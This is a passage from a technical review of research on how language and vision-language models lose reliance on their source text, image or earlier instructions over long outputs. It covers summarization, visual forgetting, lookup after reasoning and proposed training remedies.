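| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing in chunks | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
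| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| Training on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| Context-aware decoding (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 | 0.77 |

Summarizing in chunks worked best. The software cuts the article into pieces of 2,048 tokens, and the model summarizes each one and then merges the partial summaries in stages. Sensitivity fell from 10.3 to 2.0 points because the last bin rose by 11 points, while the first four rose by about 3 on average. As in document translation, shorter pieces keep the relevant source close and the prefix short. Yang and colleagues point out that this avoids the problem without solving it, because the model never writes a long text directly from a long source. Merging also adds a step in which the model works from its own partial summaries, without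 the source text it would need to correct errors in them.

AdaCAD raised sensitivity, which measures how uneven a summary's faithfulness is, to 15.8 points. This happened because the first four bins rose by an average of 5.5 points while the last stayed at 0.64. Despite the higher sensitivity, the summaries were as faithful overall as the chunked ones.

AdaCAD may not have improved the ending because the prefix largely determines the last sentences. The model's predictions would then be similar with and without the source, leaving AdaCAD little to amplify. Low reliance on the source would produce this similarity, but so would a generic closing remark, such as a stock compliment to a tennis player. Measuring the likelihood shift along these summaries would show directly whether reliance falls before the closing remarks start, which the faithfulness scores can't show.

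The sensitivity score has the opposite weakness for LongWriter, where it understates the decline. LongWriter's summaries averaged about 3,300 words, roughly four times as long as the unmodified model's, and their faithfulness dropped sharply in the fourth of five bins. That bin counts toward the baseline, so the sensitivity is only 6.5 points. Comparing the last two bins with the first three gives a drop of about 14 points, against 6 for the unmodified model. This may be the study's best evidence that length itself reduces faithfulness, since a drop that starts three fifths of the way through 3,300 words affects more than a closing paragraph.

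Cutting off the end takes less work than any of these. Belem and colleagues kept only the first five bullets of each list, which improved a combined score for correctness and coverage by between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points. The gain is small because the later bullets, though less reliable, include many correct ones. Deleting only the concluding remarks, or asking the model not to write any, would lose less correct content.

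## Reasoning at length about an image

Images are the cleanest setting for removing a source partway through generation. A model summarizing a document can copy whole sentences into its summary, and those sentences remain if an experimenter deletes the document. But a model can only describe a picture in words, so once the picture is deleted, it has only its own description and whatever information remains in its internal vectors.

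Several groups have run this test on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Deleting the image late in the reasoning usually reduces accuracy only slightly. This would happen if the model had already written down everything it needed from the image, so it is not necessarily a fault, though some researchers call it forgetting and treat it as one.

### How an image enters the context and how to delete it

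In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) describe the usual design. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter then converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens, often hundreds or thousands, normally come before the question. Every later token can attend to them in every layer.

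The key-value cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer, so the software doesn't have to recalculate the whole context for each new token. The keys determine a head's attention weights, and the values are the vectors it adds up using those weights. Deleting an image partway through generation means removing the image tokens' keys and values from the cache, so new tokens attend only to the text.

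Some information about the image survives because the question's tokens attended to it before the deletion. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs while blocking the description's tokens from attending to the image. The descriptions still named many of the same objects as the normal ones, with an overlap score of 0.4 out of 1. When the researchers instead blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the description's tokens could still attend to it. The question was only "describe the image", but its tokens held a summary of the picture.

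As with a text source, the only way to restrict the model to words alone is to rerun the text from scratch without the image.

### The test that named "visual forgetting"

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) took this approach with QVQ-72B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They used mathematical questions with pictures from the MathVista benchmark, leaving out the 30.9 percent that the model could answer without the picture. After the model had reasoned normally, they cut each reasoning trace at one of eight evenly spaced points, gave the model the part before the cut without the image, and had it finish.

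The model scored 43.1 with the image present throughout and 40.9 when the image disappeared halfway through. Removing it early could lower the score by about 20 percent. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages, which they called visual forgetting.

The text preserved information about the image only in its words, so the first half of the reasoning must have contained nearly everything the second half needed. The test is weaker evidence of a fault, because a student who has copied the lengths and angles from a diagram can also finish the problem without it. Some of the traces may even have contained the answer by the halfway point.

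### Attention to the image

Attention to the image falls along with this dependence. Sun and colleagues found that QVQ attended little to the image after roughly the first fifth of its output. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found a similar curve in eight newer models. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The decline also appeared when they recorded only the highest value from any head in any layer, so averaging over heads that never attend to images does not fully explain it.

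In an example from *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), the image's share of attention fell to almost nothing as the model reasoned. Dilution by the added tokens alone would still leave a 1,000-token image with about half of the attention after 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

With images as with text, a model's attention to evidence is a weak proxy for its use of that evidence. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to find small differences between two nearly identical pictures. In some failures, the model barely attended to the place where the pictures differed. In others, it attended to the right place but still described the change incorrectly. Raising attention to the image could help with the first kind of failure but not the second.

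### Longer reasoning and more hallucination

If a model relies less on the image as it writes, longer reasoning should produce more hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things the picture doesn't show. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. On five perception tests, every reasoning model hallucinated more than its original. Models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, did less badly than those that had first learned to imitate written reasoning.

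That comparison doesn't isolate length, because the reasoning models also had different training. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the length within each model. They averaged the model's internal vectors over long reasoning traces, subtracted the average over short ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's vectors as it wrote. A positive multiple lengthened the reasoning, and a negative one shortened it. As length increased, accuracy generally rose and then fell. Accuracy on perception tests peaked at short or moderate lengths, while mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning. On both, models did worse with an empty reasoning section than with normal reasoning.

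So some reasoning helps even with perception, but too much hurts. Even the harmful traces were fairly short, since the perception traces ran to at most about 300 tokens. The method also has a confound, because models tend to write long traces on hard questions. The added vector may therefore make the model behave as if the question were hard, as well as making it write more.

Liu and colleagues' attention results only partly fit the usual explanation of forgetting, in which the growing prefix crowds out the image. The image did receive less attention in longer traces, but they report that this attention shifted to the user's instructions rather than to the prefix.

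Tian and colleagues left the reasoning unchanged but interrupted it at commas, periods and line breaks to ask the model for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then leveled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. Misread images, or perception errors, accounted for 55.23 percent and faulty logic for 33.05 percent. They report that stopping earlier would have prevented 32.35 percent of the perception errors. But they also say that most perception errors were recoverable, which is true only if 32.35 percent is a share of all errors, equal to about 59 percent of the perception errors.

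Either way, the figure overstates the harm. An error counts as recoverable if any of several early answers was right, and on a yes-or-no question some of those will be right by luck. The figure also leaves out questions that longer reasoning got right after an early mistake. The fall of about 2 points is a better measure of the harm because it includes changes in both directions.

### Removing the image after 50 to 300 tokens

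Sammani and Deligiannis ran the broadest removal test, on eight models: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, InternVL-3.5 with 4, 8 and 38 billion, and Molmo2-8B. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks. After 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens, they deleted the image's cached keys and values from every layer but kept those for the question and the reasoning so far. The models always chose the most probable token, so that repeated runs would match up to the deletion.

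The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B. LogicVista tests logical reasoning about pictures, WeMath tests mathematics, and HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions about misleading images.

| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 | 47.54 |
| WeMath | 74.31 | 67.64 | 70.29 | 73.62 | 73.91 |
| MMStar | 62.33 | 56.87 | 60.80 | 61.13 | 61.80 |
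| HallusionBench | 75.71 | 74.24 | 75.50 | 75.60 | 75.60 |

Deleting the image at 50 tokens lowered this model's LogicVista score by 23.7 points, leaving it only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The same deletion lowered its HallusionBench score by 1.5 points. The other models' losses varied in size, but the benchmarks ranked in the same order. Across all eight models, deletion at 50 tokens lowered scores by an average of 12.3 points on LogicVista, 6.7 on WeMath, 3.2 on MMStar and 0.9 on HallusionBench. Deletion at 200 tokens lowered them by an average of 1.7 points on LogicVista and less than 1 on each of the others.

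Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that logical and mathematical problems need repeated access to the image in their intermediate steps, whereas an initial look is enough for the other two benchmarks. They identify 200 tokens as the best general point for deleting the image, since accuracy has mostly recovered and the deletion still saves memory. (It does not make the models faster.)

### Whether late access is unnecessary

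Many answers ended before the later deletions, so those deletions could not affect them. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers averaged only 109 tokens.

The paper's figures on memory roughly indicate how many answers were still in progress. They show the average share of the prompt that each deletion removed, counting zero for any answer that had already ended or that ran longer than normal after the deletion. No answer can contribute more than 100 percent, so the average is a minimum for the share of answers that the deletion reached. For Qwen3-VL-32B on HallusionBench, it was 53.1 percent at 50 tokens, 44.4 at 100, 4.6 at 200 and 1.3 at 300. The small losses at 50 and 100 tokens are therefore evidence that the model could manage without the image, but the results at 200 and 300 provide almost none. For InternVL-3.5-8B, the figure at 200 tokens was 0.00 percent and the score was identical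 to the baseline, as expected if the deletion reached no answers.

LogicVista is a fairer test of late deletion because at least 28.2 percent of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers were still in progress at 300 tokens. The overall loss of 4 points came entirely from these unfinished answers. If they made up 40 percent of the total, they lost 10 points on average, which makes it hard to argue that late access to the image is unnecessary.

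The outputs were also short for a reasoning model, because the prompts asked for a brief account of the reasoning and generation stopped at 2,048 tokens. The results are weak evidence about a trace of 20,000 tokens, in which a model might abandon one approach for another that depends on a detail of the picture it had not mentioned.

A third problem is that average accuracy doesn't show how much better a model would have done if it had checked the image again. Suppose a model misreads a 6 in a diagram as an 8 at token 40 and never rechecks it. Its answer will be wrong whether the image stays or is deleted at token 50, so deleting it doesn't lower accuracy, even though only the image could have corrected the mistake. The experiment measures how much a model's later use of the image changes its answers, so a model that never checks its first reading will show no loss.

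Sammani and Deligiannis report that deleting the video after 50 tokens does not reduce accuracy. On MVBench, that holds for the Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the largest model's score fell from 68.0 to 62.5 and the 4-billion model's from 52.5 to 48.5. Every score on this benchmark is a multiple of half a point, which suggests it has about 200 questions, so these losses would amount to 11 and 8 questions. That sample is too small to show whether the video mattered.

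### Evidence that the model has written it down

*Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026), which studies conversations about an image, points out that a small average loss may have explanations other than forgetting. Later questions may never have needed the picture, or the model may already have put the relevant fact into words. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to know which facts a question needs and when the model writes them.

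Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, questioned Qwen2.5-VL-32B about computer-drawn scenes. They first asked which quarter of a scene contained, for example, the only yellow star, and supplied the correct reply, "lower left". They then asked how many green objects that quarter contained. The first reply doesn't mention the other objects' colors, so the model had to get them from the image.

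For each response, they located two points, one just before the model wrote the color of any object other than the star and one just after it had written enough colors to determine the count. Blocking attention to the image from the first point on lowered accuracy, but blocking it from the second point on had no observed effect on average accuracy.

Blocking attention might disrupt the model in some general way, so they also replaced the image's keys and values with those of a scene in which recolored objects changed the correct count. This moved answers toward the new count at the first point but not at the second. The model had been using the content of the image and largely stopped once it had written that content out.

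Supplying the facts from outside had the same effect. When Osaka and colleagues added a written list of the objects with their colors, blocking the image did not hurt performance at any point they tested. It still did when the list left out the colors. This is the best evidence that low reliance on the source late in an output can be harmless, and it explains why the number of tokens poorly predicts when a model can do without its source. A HallusionBench question may require one fact, which the model writes in its first sentence, while a LogicVista puzzle may require a dozen.

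Words were only part of the explanation, however. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and reran them twice, once letting the question's tokens attend to the image and once blocking them from it. They then blocked the image for all tokens from the 65th on. With text that the model had originally written under normal conditions, this second step lowered accuracy from 87 to 81 percent when the question's tokens could attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 percent when they couldn't. The first 64 tokens were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from information in the internal vectors or from what that information led the model to write next. Sammani and Deligiannis kept those vectors, so their small losses can't show that the written text alone was enough.

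The experiment with the two points covers one model and one artificial task. The model may also have settled on an answer by the second point, which would make it insensitive to the image whether or not it was using the colors it had written. Osaka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

### When the written reasoning is wrong

Writing facts down is safe only if the model reads them correctly. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text and the picture disagree. (A different Shi and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding.) The researchers built 800 pairs of similar images in which a small difference, such as a changed value in a chart, alters the correct answer. After a model had reasoned about one image and reached an answer, they replaced the image with its partner, added a sentence such as "Wait,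 let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1 percent when the second image replaced the first. A difference in difficulty between the images doesn't explain the drop, because models scored about equally well on both images in a pair when they saw them separately. All 15 models got worse after the swap, and the drop was no smaller for larger models. Reasoning models lost the most accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

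This result is the strongest evidence for harmful forgetting. The model had the correct image in its context and had just written that it would check the image, but it mostly continued as before. The failure resembles the company profile example, in which the model keeps copying the wrong founding year from its own text.

The test exaggerates how often this would matter. Images don't normally change halfway through a problem, so training doesn't prepare a model for it. The prefix also contains a complete argument for the wrong answer, whereas an ordinary misreading might affect one number. The fall of about 2 points that Tian and colleagues found on unaltered images is probably closer to the effect in ordinary use.

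The models could still use the new image when a user told them to. After the same swap, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy recovered to 85.4 percent when a user message asked it to check the image again. Attention to the image rose much more after the user's message than after the model's own sentence about checking. So neither the length of the context nor a loss of information can explain the failure. A user's message also opens a new turn, which may prompt the model to solve the problem from the start instead of continuing an argument it has nearly finished.

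These results don't clearly favor either explanation. Ignoring the image late in generation did no harm on Osaka and colleagues' scenes because the text was usually right, but it did severe harm in the swap test because the text was wrong. The same behavior produces both results, and a removal test on correct text can't reveal the danger.

### Showing the image again

The most direct remedy is to insert the image again during reasoning. When Tian and colleagues did this at four points, attention to the image rose sharply each time, and average accuracy improved by about 1.5 percent over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. A similar sentence did little in the swap test. It probably helped more here because most of the text in Tian and colleagues' test was already correct, so a modest increase in attention could help without having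 to overturn a finished argument.

Sun and colleagues combined repetition with training in a method called Take-along Visual Conditioning. It trains a model on reasoning in which the image reappears partway, then shows the model a compressed copy of the image midway through each new problem. On three mathematical benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B originally averaged 33.9. Training on the reasoning data without repeating the image raised the average to 38.3, and the full method raised it to 43.2. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from learning to reason at length rather than from seeing the image again. Compressing the image by averaging each 4 by 4 block of its tokens into one gave about the same score as repeating it in full.

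Repeating the image adds tokens and computation to every answer, and someone has to decide when to do it.

### Rewarding use of the image in training

The alternative is to train the model so that it needs no help when it answers. Tian and colleagues' method, VAPO, inserts true and false statements about the image at points in the model's reasoning during training and rewards the model for judging them correctly. They report average gains of 2 to 4 percent over strong competing models.

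Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, reward attention itself, along with correct answers. One reward is for mentioning relevant visual details, especially late in the reasoning. Another is for directing attention to the parts of the image that matter to the question. The third is aimed at forgetting:

reward = 1 + (average attention to the image at the end) − (average attention at the start)

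A model can raise this score by attending more to the image at the end, but also by attending less to it at the start, which is undesirable. The reward also uses attention in the network's last layer. Sammani and Deligiannis found that this is close to the least important place to measure it, because removing the image from the last five layers barely affected accuracy in most of their tests.

The ablation results support these doubts. The original 3-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 across the seven benchmarks. The average rose to 54.8 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and to 57.6 with all three visual rewards. Removing the reward for late attention, the one aimed most directly at forgetting, lowered the average by 1.1 points, while removing the reward for visual details lowered it by 1.7 and removing the reward for relevant regions lowered it by 2.0. The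 finished model's attention to the image still declined over its output, but more slowly.

These gains come from different models and benchmarks, so the table is a guide to their rough size and not a ranking.

| Remedy | Extra work when answering | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image inserted four times | Yes | Ordinary reasoning | About 1.5 |
| Take-along Visual Conditioning, 7B | Yes | Training on the reasoning data alone | 4.9 |
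| VAPO, 7B | No | Strong competing models | 2 to 4 |
| Remember-R1, 3B | No | Rewarding correct answers alone | 2.8 |

Remember-R1 also reports a higher MathVista score than Take-along Visual Conditioning, 69.8 against 62.1 for the 7-billion-parameter versions. But the two models start from different generations of Qwen, and Sun and colleagues report 68.1 for Take-along Visual Conditioning in their paper, which would reduce the gap from 7.7 points to 1.7.

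Rewarding reliance itself is more promising. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the points where the model is least certain of its next token, and compares its predictions there and shortly afterward with and without the image. It rewards a large difference between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average likelihood shift over all the tokens the model might write next. Attending to the image doesn't raise this divergence unless it changes the model's predictions.

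A model can increase its measured dependence on the image by letting the image influence its predictions in unhelpful ways, so training must still rely mainly on the reward for correct answers. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarding correct answers alone raised average accuracy from 49.56 to 53.38, and PAPO, an earlier method that also rewards dependence on the image, reached only 53.50. Ordinary accuracy may be a poor measure of the benefit, though, since it mostly reflects problems that the model read correctly the first time. Running the swap test on these models before and after training would show whether they had become better at noticing when their own text is wrong.

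## Finding a fact in a document after long written reasoning

In many of the image-removal tests, a model could describe what it needed before the picture disappeared. Some tasks prevent this because the model must reason before it knows which fact it needs. For example, it may have to calculate a date to tell which clause of a contract applies, then go back to the contract. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) built a test of this kind in *RecaLLM*. Small models became much worse at looking up a fact, often after only a few hundred extra tokens of reasoning.

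### Solving a problem, then looking up the answer

The prompt contains a long dictionary that pairs numbers with random strings. In the direct version of the task, the model is given a number and has to return its string. In the reasoning version, the number is the answer to a math problem, which the model has to solve first. Whitecross and Rahimi varied the context length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding pairs.

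The table gives the percentage of correct strings. "Short" is the average over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and "long" is the average over contexts of 64,000 to 128,000. The "with hint" columns come from a follow-up test described below.

| Model | Direct, short | After math, short | With hint, short | Direct, long | After math, long | With hint, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
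| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Every model was worse at finding the fact after working through the math problem. Math errors explain little of this drop, since the models' math stayed accurate at every context length. In long contexts, the models mostly failed even when they looked up the fact directly, so the short contexts show the effect of reasoning more clearly.

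Dilution of attention by the extra tokens explains very little of the drop in score. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote only 236 more tokens in the short reasoning task than in direct lookup, but it scored 34.6 points lower. If attention were uniform, 236 more tokens would reduce a 4,000-token dictionary's share of it by about 6 percent.

Two other things contribute to the gap. First, some models solved the problem but never attempted the lookup. R1-Distill-Llama-8B attempted one in only 41 percent of the short cases it had solved correctly, so many of its failures look more like omitting the second half of the task than misreading the dictionary. Second, the prompt sometimes put the question before the dictionary. In the direct task, the model then has the number to look up before it reads the dictionary, and the matching entry's internal vectors can reflect that. In the reasoning task, it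 doesn't have the number until it solves the problem later. Separate scores for each question position would show how much this matters.

### Giving the model the right key

The models may have lost track of the number they had just calculated. To check, Whitecross and Rahimi took 200 traces with correct math for each model and context length, and cut each one where the model first tried to look up the string. They then added a short passage that restated the correct number and gave the exact start of the dictionary entry, such as "2880," for a comma-separated table, so the model only had to copy the characters that followed.

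This hint recovered at most about a quarter of the loss in short contexts and less than a third in long ones. These figures probably overstate the hint's effect, because the hinted traces all had correct math and an attempted lookup, while the unaided scores also include traces that lacked one or both. Forgetting the key therefore explains only a small part of the loss.

In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out 2880, listed more than 250 keys, and gave the wrong string. It gave the same wrong string when the hint replaced the list. That string had not yet appeared in the model's text, so the model was not repeating an earlier error. Checking whether such strings belong to other rows of the dictionary would show whether the model had copied from the wrong place.

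Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning itself interferes with copying by filling the context with tokens related to the ones the model needs. They didn't compare its effect with that of the same amount of unrelated text.

### How much of the loss comes from length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) come closest to that control in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts for a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler in between. The model wrote none of the filler, so any drop in performance comes from the long input.

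The filler was essays, blank spaces, or masked tokens that the model could not attend to. In another version, the spaces came before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the facts | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
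| GSM8K (school math) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

The masked condition is the most informative for this topic because masked tokens receive no attention, so they can't dilute the attention given to the facts. They only increase the distance between the facts and the question, yet accuracy still fell by 20 to 50 points. Du and colleagues link this to the positions a model sees in training, an explanation Peng and colleagues also considered for long translations. Length could also do harm by shortening a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote shorter reasoning for the same problem when irrelevant text came with it.

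The "perfect retrieval" in the title refers to reciting the facts, which Du and colleagues tested in a separate run from solving the problem, so it doesn't show that a model used the facts properly while solving the problem. On MMLU, Llama recited the facts exactly 97 percent of the time both with and without 30,000 tokens of essays, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent. Retrieval did get worse in some other tests. For example, Mistral-7B's recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the same length.

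Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be roughly compared. The task most like a dictionary lookup is adding up listed variables. On that task, 3,750 tokens of filler lowered Llama's score by 5 points with spaces and 11 points with masked tokens. In Whitecross and Rahimi's short contexts, Llama lost 53.5 points after writing about 1,260 extra tokens. If the tasks are comparable, length accounts for at most about a fifth of that loss.

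Length could matter much more in a 30,000-token trace, at least for small models. Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 0 to 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 lost less than 4 points on three tasks and improved on the fourth.

Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without filler, so some of the gain is unrelated to length. The method depends on the model identifying the facts it needs before it starts reasoning, which the dictionary task prevents.

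### Copying too much of the source

In the problem discussed so far, a model fails to copy ten characters it needs. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the opposite problem, in which models copy large parts of the document into their reasoning.

In one study, seven reasoning models worked on arithmetic problems that required 10 to 20 steps, with the relevant numbers scattered through a long text. Copying was measured as the share of token windows in each reasoning trace whose tokens also appeared in the prompt in the same order. With three-token windows and an 8,000-token prompt, this share ranged from 20.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. With a 64,000-token prompt, it rose to 29.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 41.5 to 70.8 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

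Part of that rise is automatic, because a longer prompt contains more three-token sequences for a trace to match by chance. Ten-token matches are much less likely to occur by chance, yet at 64,000 tokens they made up 52.7 percent of the windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces.

Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. When its ten-token overlap was below 40 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55 to 64 percent of the problems correctly and wrote about 21,000 tokens. At higher overlaps, its accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero, while its traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Harder problems might cause both the copying and the errors, but the pattern remained when Fang and colleagues grouped the problems by number of steps.

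What the model copied also mattered. The researchers knew which sentences each problem needed, so they measured overlap with those sentences separately from overlap with the rest of the prompt. In its correct traces, DeepSeek copied more of the needed sentences and less of everything else than in its incorrect ones. The same held for five of the six other models. Claude was the exception, but it copied so little that its result is weak evidence.

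A model can copy heavily from a source and still use its evidence poorly. While a model is transcribing a paragraph, its next token depends almost entirely on the source, so its measured reliance is very high. If the paragraph is irrelevant, that reliance doesn't help the answer. The hallucinated translations that Xu and colleagues studied also had a high source share. The transcribed text also adds to dilution in every later step. Qwen3-8B's failed lookup of 2880 had both problems. The model listed hundreds of keys and then got the one string it needed wrong.

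A model may also copy the document because it can't work out which numbers matter. In that case, making it copy less would not help it find them.

### Training models to retrieve

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for correct answers, and compared this with adding either a bonus for overlap with the needed sentences or both that bonus and a penalty for overlap with the rest. On five tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, the average score was 70.2 with the reward for correct answers alone, 61.9 with the bonus added, and 74.8 with both added. The bonus on its own seems to have encouraged copying in general, and in a larger model it doubled the length of the reasoning on one benchmark. The penalty on its own also hurt performance, in tests with shorter contexts, and only the combination taught the model to be selective.

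Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy makes copying a separate operation. The model can write a special token that opens a "recall span". Until the model closes the span, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the context. If the span so far reads "2880," the next token must be one that follows "2880," somewhere in the context. The model still chooses when to open a span and which passage to copy.

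They first trained the models on 1,600 reasoning traces with recall spans already inserted, then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks. The reward depended on the answer and on how well the recalled text matched the right evidence, with a penalty for recalling too often. Early in training, the models opened 20 to 40 spans per answer. That number soon fell to 5 to 7, while the recalled text matched the right evidence more closely.

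Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a version of the lookup task from 23.0 to 97.6 percent in short contexts and from 7.5 to 86.3 percent in long ones, although the training tasks had at most about 10,000 tokens of context. Llama's accuracy rose from 13.3 to 90.9 percent in short contexts and from 1.2 to 51.7 percent in long ones. The method looks best on this test because the training included the same kind of task. On RULER, a separate set of mostly artificial long-context tests, Qwen's average rose from 81.8 to 92.8 and Llama's from 80.9 to 87.7.

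Most of the improvement in lookup came from training rather than from blocking tokens. A version of Qwen trained the same way but without blocking averaged 72.1 percent across all lengths on lookups after reasoning, compared with 92.8 percent for the full method.

The method has costs:

- Blocking tokens made some other tasks worse. Qwen scored 62.2 on questions that combine several passages, but 70.2 without the blocking.
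- Llama's score for summarizing long documents fell from 39.2 to 31.0 after training.
- Llama used recall spans less often at 96,000 tokens and above, and its accuracy dropped along with them.

The software does not guarantee that a recall span comes from the source document, because it accepts any passage from the context, including the model's own earlier text. If a model has already written "2880," followed by the wrong string, a recall span can copy that error word for word. Limiting some spans to the source document would prevent this, but the model would then need another way to quote its own intermediate results.

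### Instructions given before the reasoning

Models also have to follow instructions given much earlier, at the start of a prompt, and several studies have tested whether long reasoning makes them less likely to do so. The strongest evidence comes from *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang and colleagues cited earlier on network designs). In its test, a user mentions something that will matter later, such as having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi. The conversation then turns to other things, and when the user says they have arrived, a good assistant reminds them about the cello.

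For the other task, Zhang and colleagues used 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They paired each problem with the same 100 reminders and kept the full reasoning of Qwen3-235B-Thinking in the context. The model gave the reminder about 76 percent of the time after problems that took roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40 percent of the time after problems that took 50,000.

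Harder problems led to longer reasoning, so length may not be the only reason the model omitted the reminder. Among traces of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder in 47.1 percent of cases when it had solved the problem and 37.8 percent when it had not. Zhang and colleagues call that gap robust, but a simple significance test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. Longer reasoning can also be a sign of a wrong answer within a single problem. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that when two attempts disagreed, the shorter one was right 60 percent of the time.

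The model's own reasoning may reduce recall more than other text does. The same model gave the reminder 61.7 percent of the time when about 40,000 tokens of unrelated dialogue replaced the math. The two tests used different samples of reminders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The information was probably still available to the model. GPT-4o answered direct questions about the early facts correctly at least 98 percent of the time with up to 100,000 tokens of context, while its success rate at giving reminders unprompted fell from over 90 percent to under 40. When the user explicitly asked for a warning, GPT-4.1's score on reminders like the cello one rose from 57.4 to 100 percent in short conversations and from 31.5 to 80.6 percent at 40,000 tokens. The fall from 76 to 40 percent therefore probably overstates how quickly models lose explicit instructions.

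In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025; not the Fu and colleagues who studied dilution) tested explicit instructions, such as answering in lowercase or ending with a set phrase. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they made a small model reason for longer about the same problems by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions it followed.

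Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction from 43.81 to 59.29 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the math from 70.00 to 63.81 percent.

Compliance falls more for some kinds of instruction than for others. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave models extra tasks alongside a formatting rule. Compliance with rules about how to end an answer fell the most, by up to 50 points, while bans on commas or certain words held up well. A ban applies at every token, so text that already follows it helps the model keep following it. A rule about a closing phrase applies only at the end, and the text before that point contains no reminder of it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and found that reasoning improved compliance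 with rules about counting and structure but reduced compliance with rules about exact wording and form.

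## Agents that build on their own earlier errors

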